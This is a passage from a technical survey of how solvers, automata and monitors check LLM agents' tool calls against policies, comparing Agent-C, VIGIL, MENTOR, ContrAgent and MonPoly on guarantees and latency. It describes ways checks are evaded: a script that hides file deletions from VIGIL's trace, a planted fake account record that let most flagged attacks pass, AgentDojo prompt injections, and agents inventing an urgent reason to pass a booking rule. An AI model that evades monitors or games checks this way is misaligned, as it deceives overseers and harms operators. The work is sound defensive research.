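The shield's design guarantees zero rule violations, provided that the environment stays within the shield's model of it. The simulator produced readings in the same format that the shield used, whereas a real robot has noisy sensors and could mistake ice for flat ground. The authors list this as an open problem. The shield also cannot check whether the LLM translated an instruction correctly. If the operator asks for a left turn and the LLM encodes a right turn, the action passes as long as it breaks no rule.

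The robot's rules are easier to guarantee than the shop's because they constrain only the robot's own actions. The controller can choose a lower speed whatever the sensor readings are, but an agent's obligations often require a tool to succeed. *MENTOR* also compiles its temporal rules into a game between agent and environment. One of its examples requires a travel booking that the booking system confirms. If the environment could refuse every booking, no strategy could guarantee a confirmed one.

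*MENTOR* defines a call as safe if a compliant complete trace still exists after it, the same criterion Agent-C uses. It prevents the agent from finishing while an obligation is open, but only up to a limit, which was 25 tool calls in its tests on MANTRA. After that, the agent could stop with the obligation unmet.

Full realizability therefore seems too strict for agents that depend on outside services, unless the developer writes obligations that allow for failure. An agent can always satisfy a rule such as "log the refund or report the problem" if reporting always works. Putting uncertain steps before irreversible ones also helps. The shop could require a successful test of the bank's service before each refund, although the service might still fail afterward.

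### When the solver reaches no verdict

Both theorems assume that the solver is right whenever it returns SAT. No procedure can decide every formula that Agent-C's language allows, although Kamath and colleagues call their solver a sound decision procedure.

The language includes addition and multiplication of whole numbers, so an Exists rule could require a call whose arguments solve a given polynomial equation. To judge even the first call of a run, the solver would have to determine whether the equation has a whole-number solution, and a theorem from 1970 shows that no algorithm can do this for all such equations. The language also allows string concatenation and string lengths under quantifiers over time, which leads to more undecidable cases. Business rules are unlikely to involve polynomial equations, but a developer can't assume that the solver will reach an answer for every rule the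 parser accepts.

Agent-C gives Z3 two minutes per query and treats "unknown" and timeouts like UNSAT. This preserves the theorems because their proofs use only the fact that an approved call follows a SAT answer. The choice comes down to one line of code:

```
if answer != SAT:    reject      # a timeout blocks the call
if answer == UNSAT:  reject      # a timeout lets the call through
```

The first version loses some permitted calls, and the second loses the guarantee.

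With obligations, however, a rejection can do harm. Suppose the agent has refunded order 51 and proposes the log entry, but the solver times out. Agent-C then blocks the call that would have fulfilled Rule 2. A timeout on the final query also does harm, because the run ends in an error and the customer gets an empty answer even though the agent followed every rule.

After a timeout, the software could instead check only the safety rules against the recorded events, which requires no search over future steps. It would let the log entry through if no safety rule forbids it, and would lose only the solver's ability to look ahead.

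Other systems avoid most of the difficulty by giving the solver simpler problems. In VIGIL, ordinary code does all the text matching, and the solver receives only the results (Li et al.). *MENTOR* evaluates its rules directly on the proposed arguments. It uses Z3 to search for permitted values to suggest after blocking a call, so a Z3 timeout would prevent a suggestion but not change the verdict.

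### State that changes after the check

Agent-C reads the state, queries the solver, and then runs the tool. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. Since a query may take up to two minutes, this is a substantial assumption for a busy shop.

For example, the retail policy in τ-bench allows an agent to cancel an order only while its status is "pending". Suppose the state function returns "pending", the warehouse ships the order while the solver is working, and the cancellation then runs. The trace satisfies the rule because it contains the old status, and no later query will reveal the mistake.

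Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in LLM agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks. In the cases they describe, an agent validates a file or a server's response, which then changes before the agent uses it. They reduced the rate of these vulnerabilities in executed runs from 12% to 8% by combining three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool.

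The interval can be very short. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines web browser agents, where the page can change after the agent selects a button but before the click arrives. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this problem is common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents.

For a solver-based checker, fusing is the most promising of the three countermeasures. The cancellation tool can recheck the order's status and cancel the order in a single database transaction, so no other process can change the status in between. The solver checks the rules about earlier calls, whose records cannot change, and the database checks the conditions on the current state.

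The solver checks one trace at a time, so it can't detect conflicts between runs. Suppose Ana opens two chat sessions and asks for the same refund in both. Both agents read that order 51 has not been refunded, and then both propose the refund. Each trace contains only one refund, so each satisfies a rule against double refunds, but the shop pays twice. A transaction that marks the order as refunded can detect the conflict and prevent the second payment.

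### Actions that leave no event

The solver's verdict applies only to the recorded trace, so the trace must include every action the rules cover. Li and colleagues state this assumption in VIGIL's threat model. They distrust the agent and the code it runs, but trust the solver, the operator's policy and the software that records the events.

In one case, VIGIL missed a violation when an agent ran a script named `secure_archive.py`, which wrote files into a ZIP archive and immediately deleted the originals. The policy required an integrity check between writing and deleting, but writing and deleting both happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace.

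How serious this is depends on the tools. The shop's agent can reach the database only through a few narrow tools, so each refund creates exactly one event. An agent with a command shell can put dozens of operations into a single call, including some the developer never anticipated. The developer can run such an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and record its file and network operations instead of just its commands. Removing the shell is simpler if the task doesn't require one.

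People can also take actions that the agent's trace doesn't record. If an employee logs a refund by hand, the trace still contains an unmet obligation, and Agent-C will not let the run end normally. A state function that reads the shop's books would detect the entry, but Agent-C's After rules can't use it because they can compare only arguments.

### Values that a language model extracts

Agent-C takes arguments from the structured call and reads the state through functions the tool developers wrote. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026), a second language model supplies the solver's facts. For each tool, a domain expert lists the variables the policy depends on, such as the customer's membership level or the time of a booking. When the agent proposes a call, the second model extracts the values of these variables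 from the conversation and the arguments. The software adds the values to the formal policy, and Z3 checks whether the policy can permit the call.

The solver's reasoning is exact, but it relies on facts extracted by the language model, which can be wrong. Suppose an airline lets customers cancel a ticket within 24 hours of booking, and a customer whose booking is five days old writes, "I only booked this last night". If the model extracts a booking age of ten hours, the solver correctly determines that the policy permits cancellation at that age, so the check passes a cancellation that the policy does not allow. Reading the booking time from the reservation database would prevent this error.

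When a fact appears only in free text, a model may be the only practical way to extract it. *MENTOR* limits the risk by restricting when the model reads and what it may return. Before the first tool call, a "labeler" model converts the user's request into structured values. After that, it reads only free-text tool outputs and assigns each one either a label from a short list or no label. The rest of the evaluation is deterministic. *MENTOR* acknowledges that the labeler still makes the shield less predictable and reports that open-weight models struggled with labeling unless they were fine-tuned.

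The check also depends on whose text the model reads. One of *MENTOR*'s travel rules allows business class only if the user has an urgent reason. Unprotected agents often invented a reason after the booking tool rejected their first attempt. Because *MENTOR* takes the reason from the user's original request, an agent can't satisfy the rule by writing a reason into its own tool call.

### One missing value, two verdicts

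An extraction can also fail to produce a value at all. Winston and colleagues permit a call if some assignment to the remaining unknown variables satisfies the policy. One could instead permit a call only if no assignment leads to a violation. Let `allowed` be true exactly when the booking is at most 24 hours old. The two queries are:

```
Permissive:  facts and policy and allowed
             Permit the call if the answer is SAT.

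Strict:      facts and policy and not allowed
             Permit the call if the answer is UNSAT.
```

They agree as long as the age of the booking is known:

| Age of the booking | Permissive query | Strict query |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | SAT, so the call runs | UNSAT, so the call runs |
| 30 hours | UNSAT, so the software blocks the call | SAT, so the software blocks the call |
| Missing | SAT with, say, 3 hours, so the call runs | SAT with, say, 30 hours, so the software blocks the call |

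In the last row, the permissive query lets the agent cancel a ticket of unknown age because the cancellation would be legal for some ages. The strict query blocks it because other ages would make it illegal. The strict query also blocks calls when an incomplete policy leaves `allowed` undetermined. Timeouts must still lead to rejection, so with the strict query the software must allow a call only if the solver returns UNSAT, whereas Agent-C requires SAT.

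VIGIL treats a condition on a missing argument as false, which can lead it to block or allow an action, depending on the rule. Suppose a rule requires every refund to come after an approval with `level = manager`. An approval without a level does not match, so VIGIL blocks the refund. But if another rule forbids refunds with `method = cash`, a refund without a method does not match, so VIGIL allows it. If the tool pays in cash by default, the agent has broken the rule. The recording software should therefore fill in default values before the check.

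The strict query works for facts about the past and present, which have a definite value even if the checker lacks it, but it would block everything if applied to the agent's future calls. A specification with both obligations and missing facts needs a combined query, which checks that some compliant continuation exists for every possible value of the missing facts. This puts a "for every" in front of a "there exists", as in reactive synthesis, and makes the query harder to solve.

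It is usually easier to make sure no facts are missing. Winston and colleagues already list the variables each tool needs, so the software can check that each one has a value before querying the solver. If the age of the booking is missing, the software can look it up in the reservation database or ask the agent to do so. Once it has the value, the two queries give the same verdict.

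## How much time the solver adds

When the shop's agent proposes `get_order(51)` before it has identified Ana, the delay consists of the time it takes to read the order's owner from the database, build and solve the formula, generate a different call, and complete the extra rounds of dialogue in which the agent asks for Ana's email address and looks her up.

Published run times often combine all these delays, but only one of them is solving time. Little of the delay from the longer dialogue is due to checking, because an agent that followed Rule 1 without supervision would need the same rounds.

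### Run times with Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues timed whole tasks on a machine with four H100 GPUs. With Qwen3-32B, the largest open-weight model they tested, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any checks, an increase of 44%. Adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, took 50 seconds with Agent-C and 28 seconds without it.

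The relative increase was larger for the two smaller models. The table shows the average seconds per ordinary task, including results for AgentSpec, which checks proposed calls against trigger rules without an SMT solver.

| Model and tasks | Unrestricted | AgentSpec | Agent-C | Agent-C relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 319 | 390 | 491 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 365 | 453 | 456 | 1.3 times |
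| Qwen3-14B, retail | 130 | 184 | 272 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 151 | 170 | 291 | 1.9 times |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 149 | 201 | 331 | 2.2 times |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 160 | 182 | 283 | 1.8 times |

The models differ less in seconds added than in ratios. Agent-C added 92 to 182 seconds per task, with no clear trend by model size. The ratios are higher for the smaller models mainly because their unrestricted runs were shorter.

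These totals include more than solver time. Comparing Agent-C with AgentSpec gives a rough idea of the solver's share, because AgentSpec also rejects calls and so also causes retries and longer dialogues. Averaged over all the ordinary tasks, AgentSpec added 76 seconds to Qwen3-32B's runs, about half of what Agent-C added. The other half includes time spent on the solver, the state functions and the grammar parser that runs beside the model. On the airline tasks, the two checkers differed by only 3 seconds, far less than the reported uncertainty of about 45 seconds. With the smaller models, Agent-C took 88 to 130 seconds longer than AgentSpec. The solver's work should not depend much on which model wrote the call, so something else probably causes part of this variation.

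The models wrote slightly fewer tokens per invocation with Agent-C than without it, so longer outputs don't explain the extra time. It must come from additional rounds or from work outside the model, but Kamath and colleagues do not report the number of rounds. An agent that completes more tasks correctly may make more calls, and on retail tasks Agent-C raised Qwen3-32B's share of tasks completed without a violation from 26% to 53%.

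The solver's timeout was two minutes, so a single query that reached it would account for most of the 147 extra seconds. On the adversarial retail tasks, runs with Qwen3-32B and Agent-C took 23 seconds on average, including solver time, so at most about one in five can have included a timeout. The true share is probably much lower, because the model spent most of those 23 seconds generating text.

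The smaller models slowed down more on adversarial tasks, probably because they kept proposing forbidden calls until their attempts ran out. Qwen3-8B took about three times as long with Agent-C as without it, and Qwen3-14B took 198 seconds instead of 24 on the airline tasks. For Qwen3-14B on the retail tasks, the appendix lists 741 seconds without checks and 83 to 123 seconds with the three checkers. The 741 is probably a misprint.

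### Where VIGIL spends its time

Li and colleagues timed the stages of VIGIL separately, on 152 recorded runs and a server with 16 logical processors:

| Stage | Average time per trace | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the agent's calls into events | 0.063 s | 1.4% |
| Compiling the written policy into rules, with a language model | 4.05 s | 92.5% |
| Checking the rules with Z3 | 0.27 s | 6.2% |
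| Total | 4.38 s | |

Checking a complete trace against every rule in the policy took 0.27 seconds, with one query per rule. A live gate has to repeat the check before each call, so a run of 20 calls would need at most about 5.4 seconds of solving, and probably less, because the early checks involve only a few events.

The model call that compiles the policy takes fifteen times as long as the solver. If VIGIL repeated the compilation before each of the 20 calls, that would add 81 seconds. Li and colleagues suggest compiling each policy once and storing the result. They call the enforcement "effectively free" at the speed of agents. That is a fair description of the solver stage, but it fits the whole system only if VIGIL reuses the compiled rules.

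Reused rules can miss later actions because VIGIL's compiler may refer only to actions and arguments that have already appeared in the run. If it compiles the shop's policy after the first two calls and the agent issues its first refund on the tenth, the stored rules may not cover refunds. Compiling against the full list of tools would avoid this.

Li and colleagues also report that the total time stays roughly constant as traces get longer, but this is weak evidence about how solver time grows. Compilation takes over 90% of the total, and the compiler's input stops growing at about 10 kilobytes, once the run has introduced most of its tools. Solver time could therefore grow several times over without changing the total much.

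### A latency budget

*SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing constraints on agents, calculates the delay of each step as the sum of model, tool and checking time. It assumes tens of seconds for a call to a strong model, up to several seconds for a tool, and at most a few milliseconds for a simple local check. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured a faster agent, based on GPT-5.5, at 3.75 seconds per step. Two language models that reviewed its steps for safety took 0.15 and 1.57 seconds per step, so VIGIL's 0.27 seconds is within the range of these existing guards.

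For a rough estimate of the checking time in one run, multiply three numbers:

```
checking time = calls × attempts per call × time per check
              = 20 × 1.3 × 0.27 s
              ≈ 7 s
```

This is an illustration, not a measurement. The 20 calls and 1.3 attempts are assumptions, and the 0.27 seconds come from VIGIL, whose queries are easier than Agent-C's. With the 3.75 seconds per step from *SAFETY SENTRY*, the same run breaks down as follows:

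| Part of the run | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without any checks | 20 × 3.75 s | 75 s |
| Checks | 20 × 1.3 × 0.27 s | 7 s |
| Rewriting the rejected calls | 20 × 0.3 × 3.75 s | 22.5 s |
| Two extra steps to identify the customer | 2 × 3.75 s | 7.5 s |

In this example, rewriting rejected calls takes three times as long as checking. Backtracking would reduce the rewriting time because the model rewrites only part of its output. Explaining the rules well in the prompt could also save more time than doubling the solver's speed, because the model would propose fewer forbidden calls.

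A checker should query the solver once per call rather than once per token. Querying at every token of a 60-token call would take 60 queries, or about 16 seconds, which adds up to about seven minutes for all 26 attempts in the example.

The average doesn't show how long the slowest queries take, though. If 1% of queries hit a two-minute timeout, the expected checking time per run rises from 7 to 38 seconds, and about one run in four contains a timeout. In such a run, the customer waits two minutes and then Agent-C rejects the call. Developers should therefore look at the slowest queries before trying to speed up the typical one.

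### What makes a query slow

Quantifiers are the main cause of the delay. An UNSAT answer can still come quickly, because the solver only has to find substitutions that lead to a contradiction. For example, it can reject an order opened at the start of the run by substituting step 0 into Rule 1. For a SAT answer, the solver has to describe infinitely many steps and establish that the rules hold at every one. A simple description often works, such as "one log entry, then End forever", but the solver has to find it. Agent-C runs a call only after a SAT answer, so every permitted call needs the harder kind of answer.

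Longer traces require more substitutions. A rule with one "for every" needs about one substitution per event. Rule 3, which forbids log entries after the books are closed, needs about one per pair of events, so a trace of 20 events requires about 190 substitutions and a trace of 200 events requires about 19,900.

Strings can also slow the solver. Comparing two known strings is trivial, but a rule may involve strings that do not exist yet, such as the arguments of a future call. If the rule also uses string length, concatenation or "contains", the solver has to reason about every possible value of those strings.

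*Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) provides measurements for a related kind of formula. It tested Z3 and cvc5, another widely used solver, on formulas that combine quantifiers with arrays. An array maps positions to values, much as a trace maps steps to events. The limit was 1,200 seconds per formula, and the reported averages imply a test set of about 1,015 formulas:

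| Solver | Formulas solved | Average time for a solved formula | Average time, counting each failure as 1,200 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 141 | 0.79 s | 1,033 s |
| cvc5 | 321 | 0.80 s | 821 s |

Most of the solved formulas took no more than a few seconds, and the others often ran until the time limit. These were research problems, so the low success rates probably don't apply to agent policies, but the split between fast answers and no answer is more relevant. If an agent's queries behave the same way, a long timeout helps little, because a query that has not finished after a few seconds is unlikely to finish within two minutes.

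The same work also used a language model to guide the solvers' search. With this guidance, Z3 solved 701 formulas but took an average of 77 seconds on each, which is too slow for a check before every tool call.

Other projects set shorter limits than Agent-C's two minutes. *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions* (2026) mainly used 24 seconds, following the rapid-evaluation standard of SMT-COMP, a competition for SMT solvers. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), in which a language model calls Z3 as a tool, limits each call to 30 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. Even these time limits are long for a customer waiting in a chat. A timeout of a few seconds would be a better starting point, ideally with a simpler check of the safety rules to fall back on.

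### Reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries in a run are nearly identical, since the rules stay the same and the trace grows by one event. Incremental solving takes advantage of this. The solver keeps its conditions between queries, and the software adds only what is new:

```
at the start:    assert the rules and the End axioms
for each call:   push                        # mark the current state
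                 assert the proposed call
                 check
                 pop                         # remove the proposal
                 if the call runs: assert its event and output
```

Agent-C uses Z3's incremental mode, which lets the solver reuse earlier results. Kamath and colleagues do not report how much time this saves, but counting the pairs of events written into the formula gives some idea. If the software rebuilds the whole formula for each call, it writes out 1,330 pairs over a run of 20 calls and 1.3 million over 200. Adding only the new pairs reduces these totals to 190 and 19,900.

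The software can also avoid some queries by keeping the solver's last solution. Suppose the solver approved the refund of order 51 because the agent could still run `log_refund(51)` and then stop. If the agent's next call is `log_refund(51)`, and the refund's real output and the current state match what the solver assumed, the software doesn't need a new query because it already has a compliant continuation.

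### Giving the solver less to do

VIGIL's solver stage is probably fast largely because ordinary code matches all text beforehand and the formulas contain no quantifiers.

Agent-C could also match text outside the solver for past and proposed calls. For a refund to a gift card, the software would check whether the payment id contains `gift_card` and pass the result to the solver. Ids that the rules only test for equality can be replaced with numbers, such as 1 for `ana` and 2 for `ben`. Future calls have no text to match yet, so the solver would treat their match results as true-or-false variables that it can set either way. It might then choose an impossible combination, such as a file name that ends in both `.csv` and `.txt`, and wrongly find that future calls can still satisfy the rules. This would not let a forbidden call through, because the software matches the real text once the model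 proposes the call.

Some calls do not need a query. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which checks an agent's plan before the run, indexes the relevant rules for each tool, so each call triggers only those rules. The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) goes further and checks only calls that change data. In a test on τ²-bench's airline tasks, it had 16 rules for six tools that change data. The agent's own model had compiled these rules from the policy document in a single call, and they passed 32 of 33 handwritten tests.

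The software can use a tool's role in the rules to decide which calls need a solver query. This is safer than skipping every call that only reads data, because Rule 1 restricts `get_order`, which changes nothing but reveals private information. Under Rules 1 and 2, `find_user` and `log_refund` appear only as calls that must happen before or after something else. An extra call to either can't break these rules, so the software can record it without a query. Trace A then needs three queries instead of five: one for opening the order, one for the refund and one for ending the run. If the shop adds Rule 3, which can forbid `log_refund`, that call needs a query again. The criterion works for rules that depend only on the order of events, but not for deadlines counted in calls.

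Another way to save time is to run a fast check first and a slower one only when necessary. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does this with a language model as the slower judge. Its deterministic checks take less than 10 milliseconds per trace, and the judge takes 1.2 seconds per call. Because the system calls the judge for only 3.1% of decisions, the average delay is 0.07 seconds per trace instead of 2.4. An SMT solver could replace the judge. The software would evaluate the safety rules directly on the recorded events and query the solver only if an obligation is open or the proposed call would create one.

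### Solving while the model writes

A solver query delays the agent only if the agent has to wait for the answer. The model often takes several seconds to write its next output, and the solver is idle during that time.

The query that checks whether the run may end is the easiest to run while the model is writing, because it depends only on the trace and not on the text of the model's final answer. The software can start it as soon as the last tool call returns, and the result will usually be ready before the model finishes.

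The software can also test each tool name in advance, since the name alone sometimes breaks a rule, as `get_order` does at the start of a run. Testing the shop's four tools at 0.27 seconds each takes about 1.1 seconds, well within a step of 3.75 seconds. With an open-weight model, the software could then mask `get_order` and avoid a rejected call. Calls that pass this test still need the normal query once their arguments are complete, and that query can delay the tool.

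Soteria moves the solver's work to a planning phase. The model first writes a plan, a graph of tool calls with conditions for choosing between branches. Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, then checks whether every path through the plan follows the rules, with a limit of 10 seconds per state. Since the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor without an SMT solver checks each call during the run.

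He et al. tested Soteria with four models on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Depending on the model, the planner took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per customer message, and its 99th-percentile time was 4.7 to 8 seconds. Soteria writes a new plan after each message, which raised the average cost of a task with GPT-5.4-mini from 3.1 to 12.5 cents.

The monitor shortened the runs. The median step took about 1 second with the monitor and about 2.5 seconds without it. He et al. attribute this to early blocking, which keeps the agent from making long sequences of mistaken calls and then having to recover from them.

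## When an automaton or ordinary code can replace the solver

When the shop's agent proposes `get_order(51)`, the checker already has everything that Rule 1 refers to: the accounts that earlier lookups returned and the owner of order 51. The formula is then ground, meaning that it contains only concrete values, and evaluating it needs no search. Ordinary code can do it:

```
identified = set()

def after_find_user(output):
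    identified.add(output)

def may_open(order_id):
    return owner(order_id) in identified
```

The first function runs after each lookup, and the second runs before each `get_order` call. For Rule 1 alone, this code gives the same verdicts as Agent-C's query, because checking a safety rule does not require looking ahead.

A solver is worth using when something is unknown, such as a later call, an argument the agent has not supplied, state the checker cannot read, or whether two rules can ever conflict. But many rules about later calls don't need a solver, because an automaton can handle them.

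### One step per call

A deterministic finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and event. Some states are accepting, and a finished trace satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in one of them. A standard construction turns any temporal formula on finite traces into such an automaton, as long as the formula's basic conditions are plain true-or-false statements, such as "this call is a refund".

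Each state represents what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For a single order, Rule 2 needs two states:

| Current state | After a refund of the order | After a log entry for the order | After any other call | If the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Owed | Clear | Clear | Rule 2 holds |
| Owed | Owed | Clear | Owed | Rule 2 fails |

There is no limit on the number of order ids, so no finite automaton can track every order at once. The checker can instead run one copy per order and create each copy at the order's first refund. The version of Rule 2 without a quantifier wrongly accepted the following trace, but the copies give the right verdict:

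| Event | Copy for order 51 | Copy for order 52 |
|---|---|---|
| `refund(51, card)` | Owed | – |
| `refund(52, card)` | Owed | Owed |
| `log_refund(52)` | Owed | Clear |
| End | Rule 2 fails | Rule 2 holds |

Checking each call takes two table lookups regardless of the trace's length, one to find the order's copy of the automaton and one to find that copy's next state. Extra states can count events, so an automaton can also enforce the shop's deadline of two calls.

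Automata can look ahead too. Before deployment, a program can mark every state from which no path leads to an accepting state. Entering such a dead state is a permanent violation, so the checker blocks any call that leads to one. Rule 3 forbids log entries after the agent closes the books. Combining it with Rule 2 gives four states for each order, plus a dead state for runs that have already broken Rule 3:

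| Refund | Books | May the run end here? | Can the run still comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Owed | Open | No | Yes, if the agent logs the refund |
| Clear | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| Owed | Closed | No | No |

The last state is dead, so the checker blocks a refund once the books are closed and blocks closing the books while a refund is unlogged. Agent-C's joint query gives the same verdicts, but here the search happened once, before the agent started.

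Combined automata can become very large, though: 43 rules with two states each could produce 2^43 combined states, almost nine trillion. Using a separate copy of the automaton for each order also misses conflicts between orders. Suppose the shop allows only one log entry per session, and the agent has refunded order 51 and now proposes to refund order 52. Each copy can still reach an accepting state by logging its own order, but the run cannot log both. Agent-C's query covers all orders at once and returns UNSAT.

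### ContrAgent's contracts

Xiao and colleagues based ContrAgent on automata. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. This lets ContrAgent distinguish a faulty service from a misbehaving agent.

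ContrAgent's formulas contain only true-or-false conditions, such as "the call is a refund", and no quantifiers over data. If a contract requires a log entry after every refund, one log entry can therefore satisfy it for refunds on two different orders. To enforce Rule 2, the shop would need a separate contract for each order.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, but only one, SOPBench, involved a live agent. SOPBench covers customer service procedures in seven domains, including banking, hotels and libraries. The procedures permit some of the requested tasks and forbid others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

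| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The second LLM blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. When the procedure was only in the prompt, switching to a weaker agent model reduced the share of forbidden tasks blocked from 94% to 45%. With ContrAgent, the share stayed at 98%.

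The same contracts did worse in a replay of recorded SOPBench runs. They caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs from many models, and only 55% of the 95 unsafe runs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that their contracts do not cover. These lower rates are hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test, and the replay probably gives a safer estimate of how much of a procedure the contracts capture.

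The other three tests also used recordings. AgentDojo is a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or another tool output. ContrAgent blocked calls whose target, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a tool output rather than the user. For GPT-4o, this would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%. However, the contracts identified legitimate targets using each task's reference solution, which a deployed checker would not have.

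R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behavior, each labeled safe or unsafe. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. On τ²-bench, it checked finished runs against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. Much of this result was due to a single rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude 3.7 completed 19% to 59% of the tasks in all four attempts without a violation.

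ContrAgent's median check took 0.10 to 0.59 milliseconds per call on a laptop, depending on the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues contrast it with Agent-C, which they say solves an SMT query at each call and relies on control over the model's tokens. Only Agent-C's backtracking version needs that control, since its reprompting version works through an ordinary API. They timed ContrAgent against guards based on language models, but not against Agent-C or any other solver. Two of the three authors have an interest in the comparison because they work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source monitoring software ContrAgent was built from.

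The time saved is modest in a typical run. In the 20-call example from the previous section, the solver took about 7 of 112 seconds. Replacing the solver with 26 checks of 0.59 milliseconds each would shorten the run to about 105 seconds. More importantly, an automaton never returns "unknown", so timeouts don't cause the checker to block permitted calls.

### Monitors that store past values

First-order monitors such as MonPoly handle data more generally than an approach that runs one copy of an automaton per object. They store values from past events in tables and look them up when a new event arrives. For Rule 1, the table would contain every identified account, like the variable `identified` in the code above. The developer writes only the formula, and the monitor derives from it which values to store.

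MonPoly's rules can also include time limits. One example rule allows an agent to export data only if the user consented less than 24 hours earlier.

Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly's rules on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and STAC. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting data, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, or operating devices and changing settings. A program assigned each tool to a class by looking for keywords in its name.

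| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| 123 harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 29.3% |
| 483 STAC attack chains | 71.8% |

A gate that interrupts 29% of harmless runs would be impractical, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend these rules only for selecting runs for human review. They trace the false alarms to the recordings rather than the logic. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no chance to approve anything. The condition "earlier approved" was therefore always false, and the rules flagged every risky tool, just as a list of keywords would have.

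A more precise rule used more of the recorded data, flagging a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, this rule reduced the share of harmless runs that raised an alarm from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%. The harmless-run figures come from only 25 runs, but the rule also removed 75 false alarms in a larger set of 700 runs from many models.

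The stored values give attackers a new target. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, 94% of the flagged attacks passed the check. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only from the response to a lookup the agent had made, and the planted line no longer worked. A solver would have been just as vulnerable, because it would have received the same false fact.

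The choice of rules can matter more than the choice of monitor. On R-Judge, the five general rules caught 24% of the unsafe records, compared with ContrAgent's 87%. Both systems are deterministic, but ContrAgent's contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks, and their conditions can match message text as well as tool names.

MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second in this study, or about 0.02 milliseconds per event. Developers can therefore check rules that compare data across calls without waiting for a solver.

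### What the agent hears after a block

Before each call, AgentLTL evaluates the formulas on the trace so far, replacing each quantifier with a list of the values found in the trace. It uses neither an automaton nor stored tables. A rule such as "eventually log the refund" can only fail at the end of the run, so AgentLTL checks it then.

Elkoussy and Perez tested this with seven models on twelve types of artificial workflow, which required between 2 and 50 tool calls. They compared three ways of handling a violation:

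- The system only scored the finished run.
- The system blocked the call with a warning, but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged.
- The system blocked the call and ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

Warnings raised the average compliance score (the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied) for five of the seven models. Ending the run produced lower scores than warnings for six models and lower scores than no enforcement for three. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 when the system could end the run. If a run ends early, the agent cannot make the remaining required calls. This also affects solver-based checkers such as Agent-C, which ends a run when the agent tries to stop before meeting an obligation.

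*MENTOR* gives the agent more help by suggesting a permitted call. It compiles its rules into a game between agent and environment, which also shows which calls would help meet an open obligation. The system tracks each object separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit the agent to book a trip from Toronto to Montreal.

In one test, a user asked for a business class flight that the travel policy did not allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. *MENTOR* suggested the same booking in economy class. A solver suits this task because the permitted value of the argument is unknown. Z3 keeps the route fixed and searches for a travel class that satisfies the rules. A developer could write the suggestion by hand if only one rule restricted the class, but a solver can also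 find a value that satisfies several rules at once.

The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly in all five attempts, on four sets of tasks from the MANTRA benchmark:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With the shield | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
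| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The shield improved every result, although some of the gains for Claude Haiku 4.5 are within the margin of error. Even with the shield, both agents failed most retail tasks at least once in five attempts. A checker can stop forbidden calls and suggest permitted ones, but the agent still has to do the rest of the task correctly.

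### Compiling a policy document into code

Many policy conditions concern a single call and the current data, such as whether the customer booked a flight within the last 24 hours. Ordinary code is enough for these, and a language model can write it. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, do this in two steps:

1. A model links each passage of the policy to the tools it governs, and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests.
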